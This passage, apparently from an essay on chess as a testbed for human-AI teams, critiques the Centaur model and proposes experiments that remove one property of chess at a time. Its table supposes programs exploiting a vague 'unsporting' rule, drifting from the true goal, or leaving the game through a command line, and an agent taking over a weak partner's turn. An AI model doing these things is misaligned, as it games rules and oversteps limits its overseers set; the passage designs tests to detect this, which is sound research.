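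Critics questioned whether Centaur works like a mind. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues reported that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, where people usually manage about seven. Evidently Centaur could make good predictions on familiar experiments without having human limits. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a theory of thinking, but less so for a designer who needs forecasts in situations like those Centaur was trained on.

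Centaur's breadth also doesn't make it realistic. In most psychology experiments, as in chess, the options and rules are fixed, and the researcher pays participants little or nothing for the outcome. A model can do well in 160 such settings and still have learned nothing about how a nurse decides when two managers want different things.

### Removing one property at a time

A finding applies to a new setting to the extent that its cause is present there, and overall resemblance is a poor guide to whether it is. The finding about weakened engines probably applies to translation, even though translation looks nothing like chess. A hospital team may closely resemble a chess team with one strong member but differ in the one rule that made the strong member helpful.

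Researchers can test a proposed cause by changing only that part of the game. Miller and colleagues suggested similar tests of their oracles, using games with chance, hidden information, or players whose interests partly agree. If a way of handling the oracles worked only in some games, people should use powerful oracles only in circumstances like those games.

Each of the five properties allows such a test in chess.

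| Property removed | Change to the experiment | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and uncontested goal | Each player also has a private aim, such as keeping her queen | Can a partner help without knowing the aim? |
| Complete rules | A referee decides whether certain moves are "unsporting" | Do programs exploit the vague rule? |
| Easy checking | A program trains on players' opinions of moves, never on results | How far does its play drift from winning? |
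| Closed world | The program enters its moves through a command line | Does it stay within the game? |
| Low stakes | Players can win or lose real money | Do their errors change? |

The third test shows why a game can be useful even for studying what games lack. The researchers would hide the true results from the program but see them themselves, so they could measure the damage exactly.

The same approach could test whether Hamade's skill-compatible agents help a weak partner only because the rules guarantee that partner a turn. Suppose the strong agent could take over the turn for a penalty of *c* percentage points of its team's winning chance. If the team would have an 80% chance after the agent's move and a 70% chance after the partner's, the agent would take over whenever *c* was below 10. Researchers could lower the penalty from game to game and see when the partner stops getting turns.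 An employer who plans to pair software with trainees would learn more from that experiment than from another win over Leela.

Tests that remove one property at a time can miss dangers that come from combinations. The danger of Wiener's war machine required both a wrong goal and no time to intervene, so a test of either one alone might end safely. With five properties, there are 5 ways to remove one and 10 ways to remove two, which makes 16 versions to test, including the original game. That is practical in chess, where a program can play thousands of games overnight, but a hospital could hardly run 16 versions of a ward.
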